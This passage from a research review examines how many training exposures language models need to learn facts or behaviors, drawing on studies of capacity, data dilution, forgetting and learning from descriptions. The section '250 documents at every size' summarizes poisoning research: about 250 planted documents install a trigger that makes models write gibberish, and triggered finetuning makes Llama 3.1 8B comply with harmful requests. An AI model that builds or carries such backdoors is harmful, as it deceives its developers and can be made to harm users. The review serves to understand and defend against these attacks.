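This doesn't mean a fact needs fewer exposures than a text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues described each event in several documents, including news articles, blog posts and encyclopedia entries, so a single pass could give a model several exposures to a fact but only one to any particular document. Choosing among four options is also much easier than reproducing 50 tokens exactly.

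### How much fits in a model

A model might fail a question because it learns too slowly or because it has no room for the fact. Allen-Zhu and Li measured this capacity directly in a 2024 paper in their series *Physics of Language Models*. They trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on biographies of up to 10 million invented people, usually wording each exposure differently. Because they had drawn every detail at random, they could calculate how much information a biography contains. A person's gender, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer total 47.6 bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

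Across the whole range of sizes, the models could store about 1 bit per parameter after 100 exposures to each person. After 1,000 exposures they could store about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, more than English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks contain together. A few pages about an assistant's character would take up almost none of that capacity.

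These models had nothing else to learn, and their capacity for useful facts after 100 exposures was 20 times lower when seven of every eight training tokens were useless text. Also after 100 exposures, Llama-style models stored about 1.3 times less than GPT-2-style ones, the opposite of the pattern Christoph and colleagues found. The two papers may disagree because they are comparing rather different models under the same names. Allen-Zhu and Li had modernized their GPT-2 by changing how it represents word order and removing dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training.

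Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, ran a similar experiment on real facts from a register of companies, such as a firm's founding date or legal representative. They defined capacity as the largest number of facts a model could learn with at least 95% accuracy. For models between 30 million and 500 million parameters, capacity rose in a straight line with size. For a model of fixed size, it rose with the number of epochs $e$ and then levelled off:

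$$C(e) = C^{*} - A \exp(-\beta e)$$

Here $C^{*}$ is the most the model can ever hold, and $A$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data. Capacity was close to $C^{*}$ after about 1,000 epochs. With fewer than about 35 epochs, the model could learn almost nothing accurately.

The figure of 35 is not a general minimum. Lu and colleagues mainly trained their models from scratch on bare facts, whereas Orhan's pretrained models could recite new sentences after two or three exposures. Lu and colleagues also tested their models on exactly the same input they used in training, so the test was closer to recitation than to factual recall. They varied the number of epochs at only one model size, so the result doesn't show whether a larger model would have started learning sooner.

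### Full, or short of exposures?

We can use Allen-Zhu and Li's figures to work out why a particular model would fail. If a model with 100 million parameters has to learn about 3 million invented people, each person takes 47.6 bits plus about 5.7 for the name, or about 160 million bits in total. The model can store only 100 million bits after 100 exposures, at 1 bit per parameter, but after 1,000 exposures it can store 2 bits per parameter, or 200 million bits, which is enough.

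| Parameters | People | Bits to learn | Exposures to each person | Bits the model can store | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 3 million | 160 million | 100 | 100 million | Fails: too few exposures |
| 100 million | 3 million | 160 million | 1,000 | 200 million | Learns nearly everything |
| 100 million | 6 million | 314 million | 1,000 | 200 million | Fails: full |
| 200 million | 6 million | 314 million | 1,000 | 400 million | Learns nearly everything |
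| 200 million | 3 million | 160 million | 100 | 200 million | Learns nearly everything |

You can tell the two failures apart by training longer on the same facts, which fixes the failure in the first row but not the one in the third. Lu and colleagues deliberately produced the third-row failure by giving a model 10% more facts than its estimated limit. The model couldn't learn them all within 3,000 epochs.

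The first and last rows show that doubling the model's size lowers the threshold for the same 3 million people from between 100 and 1,000 exposures to 100 or fewer. Both models store 1 bit per parameter after 100 exposures, so the larger one is no better at using its parameters. It needs fewer exposures only because it can hold the same facts with fewer bits in each parameter. If the number of people had doubled along with the number of parameters, the threshold would have stayed the same.

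This makes most of the evidence on model size ambiguous. Both Lu et al. and Allen-Zhu and Li show that larger models can store more facts, but neither shows that a larger model learns faster than a smaller one when both have spare capacity.

In the results of Christoph and colleagues, larger models did better on the same facts after the same number of exposures. Larger models may need fewer exposures to learn a fact, but the smaller models may instead have run out of room. At 2 bits per parameter, even the larger Llama model in the study could hold at most about 720 million bits, and Wikipedia may well contain more than that. Lu and colleagues found that models without room for every fact favor frequent ones. Such models would therefore do worst on rare facts, which is where the smaller models fell behind. Limited capacity could also explain the results of Kandpal and colleagues and of Mallen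 and colleagues.

Chang and colleagues provide the best evidence that larger models learn from fewer exposures. Their 120 descriptions would take up very little of a billion-parameter model's capacity, yet the larger model still gained more from each exposure. (The smaller model might already have been full after 500 billion tokens of pretraining, but new text can overwrite old knowledge.) Their experiment is also the closest to the situation of a developer who has a few pages to teach a model and isn't limited by its capacity. However, it compares only two model sizes, and it measures how far an exposure moves a model towards the answer, not how many exposures the model needs to answer correctly.

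## Does the count of exposures matter, or their share of the training data?

Whether the count or the share matters depends on what the model has to learn. Models learned a simple planted behavior from about the same number of documents, regardless of how much other text was in the training data. But models learned almost none of a set of invented biographies until the biographies made up a large enough share of the data. This matters for any claim about model size because developers usually train larger models on more text, which makes 100 exposures a smaller share of the total.

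Suppose the number of exposures a model needs depends on its size $N$ and its total training tokens $D$ like this:

$$E \propto \frac{D^{\,b}}{N^{\,a}}$$

Here $a$ measures how much size helps and $b$ measures how much dilution hurts. $b$ is 0 if only the count matters, and 1 if only the share matters, since doubling the data then doubles the exposures needed.

### 250 documents at every size

An attacker who can add documents to a language model's training data might use them to plant a hidden behavior. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the attacker needs more documents when the model and its training data are larger. The behavior tested was producing gibberish whenever the prompt contained a certain trigger phrase.

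They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using compute efficiently. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random through the data and trained each combination of model size and document count three times. To test whether the planted documents had worked, they had the models continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. A rise of more than 50 with the trigger meant the text was noticeably degraded.

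The models did not learn the behavior from 100 documents, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, about a 22-fold difference. The behavior also appeared at a similar point in training for every size, especially with 500 documents.

Finetuning gave much the same result. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger followed them, and varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Success depended almost entirely on the number of planted examples. They summarized the results with a fitted formula for the success rate $S$, given $\beta$ planted examples in a dataset of $n$:

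$$S = 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

Under this formula, a dataset 100 times larger requires only three or four more planted examples. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit about as well, but a strong effect of dataset size would be easy to see over that range. They taught OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German. Its success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 examples with all three dataset sizes.

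Learning rate had a larger effect than a hundredfold change in the amount of clean data. Lowering GPT-3.5 Turbo's learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number of examples it needed from 20 to 90.

### Does size not help, or does it offset dilution?

In the main pretraining runs, $D$ grew in proportion to $N$, so the formula above reduces to $E \propto N^{b-a}$. A constant count therefore implies only that $a$ and $b$ are about equal. Both could be zero, in which case neither size nor dilution matters. Both could also be large, in which case larger models would need fewer exposures for the same $D$, but the additional text they trained on cancelled that advantage. Souly and colleagues consider the second possibility and cite earlier work that found larger models more susceptible to planted data.

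To separate the effects of count and share, you have to hold model size fixed and change the amount of data. Souly and colleagues did this for their two smaller models, which they also trained on half and on double the usual number of tokens. With both amounts, 250 documents still worked and 100 still did not. This rules out a pure effect of share. If $b$ were 1, the fourfold increase from half to double the data would have raised a threshold between 100 and 250 documents to between 400 and 1,000, and the runs with double the data would have failed at 250.

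But it doesn't show that $b$ is zero. The threshold could have risen by a factor of up to 2.5 and stayed between 100 and 250, so $b$ could be as high as about 0.66. By the same reasoning, $a$ could differ from $b$ by as much as 0.3 in either direction. So $a$ could still be 0.67, the exponent that fits the recitation thresholds of Xu and colleagues. With that $a$ and a $b$ of 0.5, for example, every model would have passed and failed exactly as it did.

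The perplexity curves are more informative than the pass marks because they show the behavior developing as the planted documents accumulate. Souly and colleagues found that success at a given number of planted documents was similar regardless of the amount of clean data, so $b$ is probably well below 0.66. They also note that this relationship was more consistent in larger models, but they varied the amount of training data only for the two smallest models.

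Souly and colleagues also tested the language-switching behavior by resuming the training of Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model. Planted text made up between 0.1% and 5% of the data, and success again depended on the number of planted samples. The model needed more samples in total when many of them were in the same batch. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on the behavior, so putting many samples into one update partly wastes them.

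These runs lasted only 300 updates, and even the lowest share was about 600 times the share in the 13-billion-parameter pretraining run. A model has little time to forget between exposures that are so close together, so the evidence that dilution has no effect is stronger for dense exposures than for the sparse ones in ordinary pretraining. Dilution seems to matter little for this kind of behavior, and if so, model size can't be helping much either.

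### Is a trigger like a fact?

A planted trigger is a useful test because the researchers know exactly how many exposures the model had and can measure the behavior throughout pretraining. But a trigger differs from a fact or a description in ways that probably make it less sensitive to dilution.

Every planted document teaches the same short rule. The responses also require no new knowledge, since a language model can already produce nonsense or German. The trigger is so unusual that ordinary text does little to change what the model has learned about it. Later training can more easily change what the model learned from a sentence about the Tolvane library, because it includes many other sentences about libraries and closing times.

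A good backdoor also responds only to its exact trigger, whereas a description of an assistant's character has to affect conversations that look nothing like the description. Souly and colleagues counted it as a success when a similar-looking phrase did not set off the language switch. Their planted documents also demonstrated the behavior rather than describing it, and they leave open whether more complex behaviors need more data.

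In an experiment by Wei and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter model memorized less of the passages and biographies when the same number of copies appeared in a corpus five times as large. They conclude that memorization depends on a text's share of the corpus. Their comparison shows that the number of copies alone doesn't determine how much the model memorizes. To show that the share alone does, they would also need to find that, say, 16 copies in the smaller corpus had the same effect as 80 in the larger one.

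Forgetting could explain much of the effect. Wei and colleagues trained additional 1-billion-parameter models with the inserted texts appearing during only part of pretraining. When all the insertions fell in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorized the texts, but when they all fell in the last quarter, it had memorized more than a model trained with the same insertions spread throughout. The count and the share were the same in every case, so predicting memorization also requires knowing when the exposures happened.

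Adding other text can even help a model learn from a fixed set of examples. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) finetuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 600 examples of giving one user outdated names for birds. Trained on these alone, the model took on a nineteenth-century persona in at most 10% of its answers to that user. When the researchers added 20,000 examples of giving other users modern bird names, the figure rose to about 72%. They suggest that the contrast helped the model connect the old-fashioned answers with the user instead of with the task. The extra data has to resemble the original examples, and general instruction data had no such effect in this experiment. In a related experiment, the model still needed a minimum number of the original examples, and adding more data became harmful once the average batch contained fewer than one of these examples.

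### Biographies below a critical share

The strongest evidence that share matters comes from Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They mixed biographies of invented people, modeled on those of Allen-Zhu and Li, into educational web text and trained Pythia models of different sizes on the mixture. They then gave each model the start of a sentence ("Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is") and checked whether it supplied the exact answer. This is easier than answering a freshly worded question, because the sentence followed one of the patterns used in training.

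Gu and colleagues found that accuracy stayed near zero until the biographies' share of the training data passed a threshold, then rose. For a 70-million-parameter model trained on 32 billion tokens, including biographies of 320,000 people, accuracy stayed near zero as the share rose from 0.1 to 0.25 and began to improve steadily only above 0.3. For a 410-million-parameter model trained on biographies of four times as many people, accuracy stayed near zero up to a share of 0.3 and reached 80% at 0.4. When the researchers kept the share fixed and increased the model's size, accuracy stayed near zero up to a certain size, then quickly rose above 60%. That size was smaller when the share was larger.

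When the length of training stays the same, a small share also means few exposures, so these results don't separate count from share. Gu and colleagues separated them in another set of runs. They trained the 70-million-parameter model with the biographies at three different shares of the data, and adjusted the length of training so that the model went through the biographies about 400 times in each run.

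| Share of biographies | Total training tokens | Exposures to each person | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 16 billion | about 400 | 87.1% |
| 0.4 | 32 billion | about 400 | 39.7% |
| 0.2 | 64 billion | about 400 | 0.5% |

Random guessing would score 0.4%. With the same model and the same number of exposures, dilution alone cut accuracy from 87% to almost zero. The pattern held when Gu and colleagues changed the batch size or the learning rate.

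At a share of 0.2, accuracy stayed near zero even when training was extended until each biography had appeared hundreds or thousands of times. If only the count mattered, the training needed to reach a given accuracy would rise in proportion to $1/r$. It rose linearly at first, but then exponentially or faster. Below the critical share, the exposure threshold $E$ may not exist in practice.

They saw similar jumps in models with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, but those runs were short and used at most 20,000 biographies.

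### Dividing limited capacity

The 70-million-parameter model had enough total capacity to store the biographies of 320,000 people. The biographies contain less than 20 million bits, and a model of that size can store about 140 million at 2 bits per parameter. Gu and colleagues argue that the model used its capacity for web text instead.

"Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition" treats a well-trained model as if it were solving a knapsack problem, using each bit of its limited capacity where it reduces the overall loss most. For biographies, how much another bit reduces the loss is fixed by how often the fact appears in the training data. For web text, each additional bit helps less, because the model learns the most useful patterns first. A small model still has useful patterns in web text to learn, so it uses no capacity on the biographies. A larger model eventually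 reaches the point where the next bit reduces the loss more if it goes to a biography, and from then on it learns the biographies quickly.

The argument also predicts how the critical point moves with size. If a model with capacity $M$ has a loss on web text of $C + A M^{-\alpha}$, where $C$, $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants, another bit spent on web text reduces that loss by $A\alpha M^{-\alpha-1}$. A fact becomes worth learning when its frequency in the training data reaches about the same value:

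$$f_{\text{thres}} \propto \frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

To test this, Gu and colleagues varied widely how often the biographies of 10,000 people appeared, with biographies making up 1% of the training mixture. For each model size, they looked for the frequency below which accuracy fell under 80%. This threshold was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.152, so doubling a model's size cuts the frequency it needs by about 55%. The loss on web text gave an $\alpha$ of about 0.283, which predicts an exponent of 1.283, reasonably close to the measured value.

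The theory also predicts that a model can learn more from fewer biographies, since each person then appears more often. At a share of 0.2, a 410-million-parameter model trained on 1.28 million people scored no better than chance. It scored about 40% when trained on a random 720,000 of them, with roughly 90 exposures per person, but only 1.2% when trained on 800,000, with roughly 80. A small difference in exposures can therefore greatly change how much a model learns.

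This law is compatible with Souly and colleagues' main result. A threshold frequency that falls as $N^{-1.15}$ means $b$ is 1 and $a$ is 1.15. If data grows in proportion to model size, the number of exposures needed then falls only as $N^{-0.15}$, or by about 37% between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. An experiment with 100, 250 and 500 documents could easily miss a drop that small. The two results conflict only where Souly and colleagues changed the amount of data and kept the model size fixed. There, Gu and colleagues' law predicts that four times as many documents would be needed.

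The knapsack argument may explain why the trigger could be an exception. A birth date takes about 15 bits to store and helps the model predict only a few tokens. A rule such as "after this phrase, write nonsense" probably takes very little capacity and helps with the whole response, so it could be worth learning even when it is extremely rare. Nobody has tested this explanation by planting a trigger and a set of facts at the same frequencies in one training run.

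### When each result should hold

A fixed count of exposures should be a good guide when the model has to learn one compact rule with a distinctive cue and the exposures are spread through training. Spreading them out matters even for triggers. When Souly and colleagues put all the planted examples at the start of finetuning, training on about 100,000 later examples without the trigger almost completely removed the behavior.

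Share should matter more when a model has to learn many unrelated facts and is small compared with everything else in its training data. Gu and colleagues' theory also assumes that the model has trained long enough to divide its capacity well, which may not be true early in pretraining or in a short finetuning run. The sharp boundary also depends on the facts being alike. Gu and colleagues expect a less obvious jump in mixed material such as Wikipedia, where some facts are easier to learn than others, although they did find that larger open models could answer questions about less popular subjects.

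A description of an assistant's character could fall into either case, depending on how a developer uses it in training. In Gu and colleagues' theory, the threshold applies to the frequency of each fact, not the total amount of material, so even a description a few pages long is subject to it. If a developer mixes the description into pretraining, each statement has to make up a large enough share of the data to be learned alongside the web text, and a larger model should be able to learn from a smaller share. In a finetuning run that consists mostly of documents about the character, the share is already high, so the number of exposures is more likely to be the limit.

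## Why would a larger model need fewer exposures?

A small model may need more exposures to a rare item because it loses most of what it gained from one exposure before the next arrives. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, attribute much of the advantage of larger models to this forgetting. An update on a rare item moves the parameters slightly toward predicting it. The next few hundred updates come from common text, and in a small model they change the same parameters back. A larger model has spare parameters, so part of the change survives and the next exposure can build on it.

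Two older explanations are that larger models may have more capacity, which is the basis of the knapsack argument, or that they may learn more from each example, which researchers call sample efficiency. The explanations differ on how the exposure threshold $E$ falls with model size and on whether a small model can always catch up.

### How common text undoes a rare update

Huang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that has one neuron and two unrelated tasks, one common and one rare. The neuron points in some direction, given by an angle $\theta$. At 0° it is perfect for the common task and useless for the rare one, and at 90° it is the other way round. Each rare example turns the neuron towards 90° and each common example turns it back. If a rare example leaves the neuron at a small angle $\theta_0$, then after $G$ common examples the angle is about

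$$\theta_G \approx \theta_0\, e^{-2\eta G}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.01, about 14% of the rare update would be left after 100 common examples and 0.03% after 400. The next rare example would start almost from nothing, and this could go on forever. With a second neuron, each neuron can specialize in one task.

Spare neurons wouldn't help if common text kept changing them too. But common text has less effect once the model has learned it well. Huang and colleagues prove that the gradient from the common tasks, $G_F$, has an upper limit:

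$$\|G_F\| \le 2\sqrt{\lambda_1\, \delta_F}$$

Here $\delta_F$ is the part of the common tasks that the model has not yet captured, and $\lambda_1$ measures the importance of their most useful feature. If $\delta_F$ is a hundredth as large in a larger model, the limit falls to a tenth of its previous value. Common text still makes up nearly all of the training data, but it changes the larger model little because that model has already captured most of the common tasks.

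*Learning Under Forgetting* (Gao, Zhang and Sun, 2026) presents a simpler model that makes it possible to count exposures. Each pattern has a strength between 0 (not learned) and 1 (fully learned). An exposure closes a fixed fraction of the gap to 1, and every update removes a fixed fraction of the current strength. Suppose an exposure closes 10% of the gap, exposures are evenly spaced, and the language model passes the test when the strength reaches 0.5.

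| Strength kept until the next exposure | Exposures needed to pass | Limit on strength |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 15 | 0.53 |
| 80% | No number is enough | 0.36 |

A fairly small difference in forgetting doubles the threshold, and a slightly larger one eliminates it. But Gao and colleagues' equation has no term for model size, so it can explain an effect of size only if larger models forget less between exposures.

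### Which features a model has room for

Huang and colleagues tested their account on small networks that learned 32 regression tasks at once. A network had to compress each input into $N$ numbers, where $N$ is its width, and compute the answer from those. Each task depended on several features of the input. The utility of a feature is

$$u = \pi\lambda$$

where $\pi$ is how often its task appears and $\lambda$ is the feature's strength, or how much it contributes to the answer. The network's total loss is the sum of the utilities of the features it leaves out, so the best network of width $N$ keeps the $N$ features with the highest utility.

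A rare feature therefore gets a place only if it is at least as useful as the weakest common feature that the network would otherwise keep. If $\mu_N$ is the utility of the $N$th most useful common feature, the critical width for a rare feature with frequency $\pi_r$ and strength $\lambda_r$ is

$$N_{\text{crit}} = \min\{\, N : \mu_N \le \pi_r \lambda_r \,\}$$

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the $j$-th common feature has a utility of $0.8/j^2$, which gives 0.8 for the first, 0.2 for the second and 0.008 for the tenth. A rare feature with a utility of 0.002 needs a width of 20, because $0.8/20^2 = 0.002$. In a network of width 10, the weakest common feature is four times as useful as the rare one and would displace it again. A feature ten times rarer, with a utility of 0.0002, needs a width of 64. The number of parameters in a transformer of fixed depth grows roughly with the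 square of the width, so in this example a feature ten times rarer needs a model about ten times larger.

This part of the account is the knapsack argument in different terms and leads to the same power law that Gu and colleagues derived for biographies. Huang and colleagues also explain how training produces this result, one update at a time.

The networks behaved as the theory predicts. When each task had only one feature, a network of width $N$ learned the $N$ most common tasks almost exactly. In the version with several features per task, Huang and colleagues extended training from 100,000 updates to 1 million, and the narrower networks still did not learn the tasks they had missed. Every network could represent a solution to any one of the tasks, so the missed tasks were not too hard for the narrower networks.

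### The same examples with longer gaps

To isolate forgetting, Huang and colleagues withheld the rarest task for $G$ updates, then gave the network all the missed examples in a single batch. They varied $G$ from 64 to 1,280, and at the longest gap the rarest task filled about three-quarters of that batch. The task's overall frequency was the same in every run.

Networks of every width learned less of the rare task when the batches containing it were further apart, but the effect was far larger in narrow networks. In a narrow network, the task's features appeared after each of these batches and almost vanished before the next. Medium-width networks learned the task only if the gaps were short. Wide networks kept enough of what they gained from each batch to learn the rest over time.

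The number of rare examples and their share of the data did not change, so neither can explain these results. But longer gaps also meant fewer updates on the rare task, because each of those updates contained twenty times as many rare examples at a gap of 1,280 as at a gap of 64. Souly and colleagues suspected that packing examples together in this way wastes some of them. That could explain part of the decline as $G$ increased, but not why the same gap harmed narrow networks more. The vanishing features are also direct evidence of forgetting.

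### Hidden rules in ordinary text

Huang and colleagues then pretrained OLMo models of five sizes, from 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text with an invented task mixed in. They picked 100 random tokens and gave each a hidden number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, each example had two of these tokens followed by a third that showed whether the first had the lower number. In "address analyze pony", for example, "pony" meant "true". In the modular addition task, the third token had a number equal to the sum of the first two numbers, minus 100 if the sum reached 100. The models were trained on half of the 10,000 possible pairs and tested on the other half, which required them to work out the hidden numbering.

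The frequency ranged from about 1,000 examples per batch to one every ten batches. At one example per batch, the full run of 50,000 updates provides about 50,000 exposures to the rule but only about ten to each pair. Larger models learned the tasks at lower frequencies than smaller ones, and they answered correctly on pairs they had never seen. Modular addition was harder, and only larger models trained at the higher frequencies learned to apply the rule to new pairs.

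Spacing also mattered here, but less. Huang and colleagues tried one comparison example in every batch, 10 examples every 10 batches, and so on up to 100 examples every 100 batches. Short gaps barely changed the loss on the task, but longer gaps raised it.

They also measured interference directly. For the comparison task, they computed the direction in which the parameters should move to reduce the loss on all 10,000 pairs. They then compared this direction with the gradient from the other text in each batch, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.10 ± 0.09 in the 20-million-parameter model and almost exactly zero (± 0.02) in the 1-billion-parameter model. These figures cover only the first-layer neurons with the largest gradients on the task.

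A positive average overlap means that the other text pushed the small model slightly towards the task, which should help it. Huang and colleagues attribute the overlap to random collisions, so the harm presumably comes from how much the overlap varied from batch to batch. Geometry explains some of the reduction in the larger model. Two random directions in a space of $d$ dimensions have a typical overlap of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, and the larger model's hidden layers are about 11 times as wide. If the measurements used the same number of neurons, chance alone would make the spread about three times smaller, compared with the four or five times that Huang and colleagues measured. This is consistent with their account, because the extra dimensions allow a larger model to keep its updates apart.

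### Rules and single facts

Huang and colleagues trained no model larger than 4 billion parameters. They did not test overtrained models, which are trained on far more text than is usual for their size, or tasks that are extremely rare or extremely common. They regard their language-model results as supporting evidence and their explanation as compatible with the older explanations.

A more important limitation for the exposure threshold is that both injected tasks follow a rule. Every pair of tokens carries some information about the same hidden numbering, so an exposure to one pair can help with the others. But a model can't learn when the library in Tolvane closes from the opening hours of other libraries. A single fact might therefore depend even more on retention, because only exposures to that fact can restore it if the model starts to forget it. But it might also take so few parameters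 that it faces little competition for them.

There is good evidence that later training overwrites what a model learns from individual items. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) tracked documents inserted once into OLMo 2's training data and found that later updates erased most of the trace each one left. At the end of training, documents inserted early were about as detectable as those inserted much later, so measuring only then would have missed the erasure. The paper attributes this similarity to the learning-rate schedule. Presumably early documents left stronger traces because the learning rate was higher, and then lost more of them.

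How well a model remembers a fact can depend more on what it trains on next than on how it learned the fact. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?*, accuracy on earlier facts depended on whether the later facts came as varied examples, but varying the examples of the earlier facts made no clear difference. Forgetting was also sometimes incomplete, since the original statement could remain more probable than before training even after the model had stopped answering questions about it.

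It is less clear whether larger models forget single facts more slowly. Tirumala and colleagues, as cited by Gao and colleagues, found that larger models memorize faster and forget less. But in Chang and colleagues' experiment, the larger model gained more from each exposure without clearly forgetting more slowly, which favors sample efficiency over retention as the explanation.

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, found that model size affects forgetting in general. They pretrained models of different sizes until all had the same loss on English text, then finetuned them on Spanish. The larger models forgot less English. In a similar experiment with web text followed by mathematics, larger models again forgot less, but continuing to train on the web text reduced forgetting much more than size did. They attribute the effect of size to spare capacity, so they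 treat forgetting as a result of the model being full.

### Is it just capacity or sample efficiency?

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the purest version of the capacity explanation. It supposes that knowledge comes in separate units, which a model either has or lacks. If each unit takes $C$ parameters, a model with $N$ parameters can learn about $N/C$ of them, and it learns the most frequently used ones first. Each unit also needs a minimum number of training examples, $\tau$, which is the same for every model. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) restates the argument for models that see the same corpus several times, and assumes that further passes teach no new rare skills.

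Under these assumptions, $E$ is a step function of model size. It equals $\tau$ for any model with room for the item and is undefined for any model without room. Michaud and colleagues saw such steps in small networks trained on 500 subtasks. Each subtask had a rough minimum network size, and networks smaller than that did not learn it. In Pythia language models, however, the loss on most tokens improved gradually over several model sizes. The researchers suggest that most predictions draw on many units at once, so a real threshold may look smooth even if capacity is the whole explanation.

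The smaller models can't be running out of total storage space on the comparison task. The order of 100 tokens takes only about 525 bits to store. At the 2 bits per parameter measured in *Physics of Language Models*, or the 3.6 estimated in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), even the smallest of Huang and colleagues' models could store thousands of such orderings. The capacity explanation therefore works only in the form of the knapsack argument.

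*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reported that larger models are "significantly more sample-efficient", and sample efficiency has been part of the case for large models since then. The paper measured average loss on text, so its result doesn't show how many exposures a model needs to learn an individual fact. It also doesn't explain why larger models are more efficient.

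Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023) propose a mechanism in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*. They trained networks on a task like finding which few of many switches control a lamp, when flipping any one of those few reverses the lamp's state. The examples look like random noise until the network finds the right combination. A wider network starts with more randomly initialized neurons, so it is more likely to have a few that happen to be close to the answer and can learn from little data. The authors derive a lower bound on the product of the numbers of parameters, updates and examples, so for a fixed number of updates, doubling the parameters could at best halve the examples needed. In their experiments, wider networks could succeed with smaller datasets.

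This mechanism explains how models learn hidden rules, such as modular addition, better than how they learn facts. The sentence about the Tolvane library states its closing time, so the model doesn't have to search for a hidden combination. A larger model might still gain more from each exposure to a fact, as Chang and colleagues found, but the explanation would have to be different.

### Can a small model catch up?

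| Explanation | Threshold for a common item | Threshold for a rare item | Effect of longer gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample efficiency | Falls with size | Falls with size, but exists for every model | None |
| Capacity | Same for every model | Missing below a certain size, constant above it | None |
| Interference | Depends little on size | Missing below a certain size, falls with size above it | Raise the threshold, mostly in small models |

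If sample efficiency were the only difference, a small model could always make up for its size with more exposures. Huang and colleagues argue from the usual formula for the loss of a model with $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens that it can't:

$$L(N, D) = L_0 + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

More data shrinks the last term but doesn't change $A/N^{\alpha}$, so a sufficiently small model never reaches the loss of a large one. The formula may not hold for unlimited data, and it doesn't show what the small model fails to learn.

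For a better test, Huang and colleagues used their OLMo runs to compare models of different sizes at points in training where the models had the same loss on ordinary text. When the comparison task appeared about 10 to 100 times per batch, these models also had roughly the same loss on the task. Larger models reached those losses sooner, as sample efficiency predicts. At one example per batch, or one in about 4 million tokens, the smaller models stopped improving one after another while the larger ones kept improving.

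So a small model may never learn a sufficiently rare item, however many times it sees it. The OLMo runs lasted only 50,000 updates, too few to prove that the smaller models would never have recovered. But the narrow regression networks did not recover in 1 million updates, and Gu and colleagues' 70-million-parameter model had learned almost none of its biographies after about 3,000 exposures to each. Gu and colleagues also found sharp thresholds when they replaced the biographies with examples of calculating the slope between two points, so the pattern appears for both facts and rules.

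These results rule out sample efficiency as a complete explanation, but capacity and interference both predict a missing threshold. Interference also predicts that larger models have a greater advantage when exposures are further apart, and the recitation experiments partly test this. Orhan's closely packed exposures gave larger models an advantage of only about one exposure. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the exposures were thousands of updates apart, and the threshold fell fourfold between 1 and 8 billion parameters. This contrast favors interference, but *Democratizing AI* also used closely packed exposures and found a very large difference between 13 and 70 billion parameters, which forgetting between exposures can't easily explain.

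Whether a small model ever learns an item also depends on the training mixture. A model that never learns an item at one example per batch may learn it at ten, and Huang and colleagues suggest that raising an item's frequency may be more efficient than enlarging the model. Finetuning mainly on the item raises its frequency further, which removes most of the competing text and leaves few updates between exposures. If interference is the main reason larger models need fewer exposures, size should matter less in such finetuning than in pretraining.

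## Do larger models act better on descriptions they were trained on?

Larger models are better at acting on descriptions they were trained on, provided that the descriptions come in many wordings and nothing else in the training data contradicts them. But larger models are also better at most tasks when the description is in the prompt, so part of the improvement doesn't come from what they learned from descriptions in training. When researchers tested a choice that takes almost no skill, descriptions had less than twice as much effect on a model with over 400 times as many parameters.

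### Seven chatbots that nobody demonstrated

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, invented seven chatbots and finetuned models on descriptions of them. For example, Pangolin answers in German, Aardvark gives a country's international calling code, and Quokka replies to everything with the same sentence about being helpful, harmless and honest. The training text never included a reply from any of the chatbots. Each test prompt gave a chatbot's name and an input, and the model had to write the chatbot's reply. If the input to Pangolin was an English question about the weather, the model passed by answering in German. The score was the average accuracy over the seven chatbots, with 100 inputs for each.

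Repeating the descriptions didn't work. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, trained on 300 copies of one sentence per chatbot for up to five epochs, a maximum of 1,500 exposures to each sentence. It scored at most 6%, and did better after one epoch than after five. Without finetuning it scored 2%, and Berglund and colleagues attributed the difference to noise in the automatic grading of one task.

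They then had ChatGPT write 300 paraphrases of each description and trained GPT-3 on those for a single epoch, after which it scored 17%. Replacing just a tenth of the copies with paraphrases, while keeping the dataset the same size, was enough to raise accuracy clearly above that of the untrained model. Some of the paraphrases added details that the original sentence lacked, so they were partly auxiliary views.

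Demonstrations of other chatbots also helped, but only when combined with paraphrases. Berglund and colleagues added three more chatbots and trained the model on both descriptions and 50 demonstrations of each, so that it could learn that a chatbot behaves as described. This raised GPT-3's accuracy on the original seven chatbots from 17% to 37%. They used this version of the training data to compare model sizes, and got the following results for GPT-3.

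| Behavior described | 0.4 billion parameters | 1.3 billion | 6.7 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats one fixed sentence | 60% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
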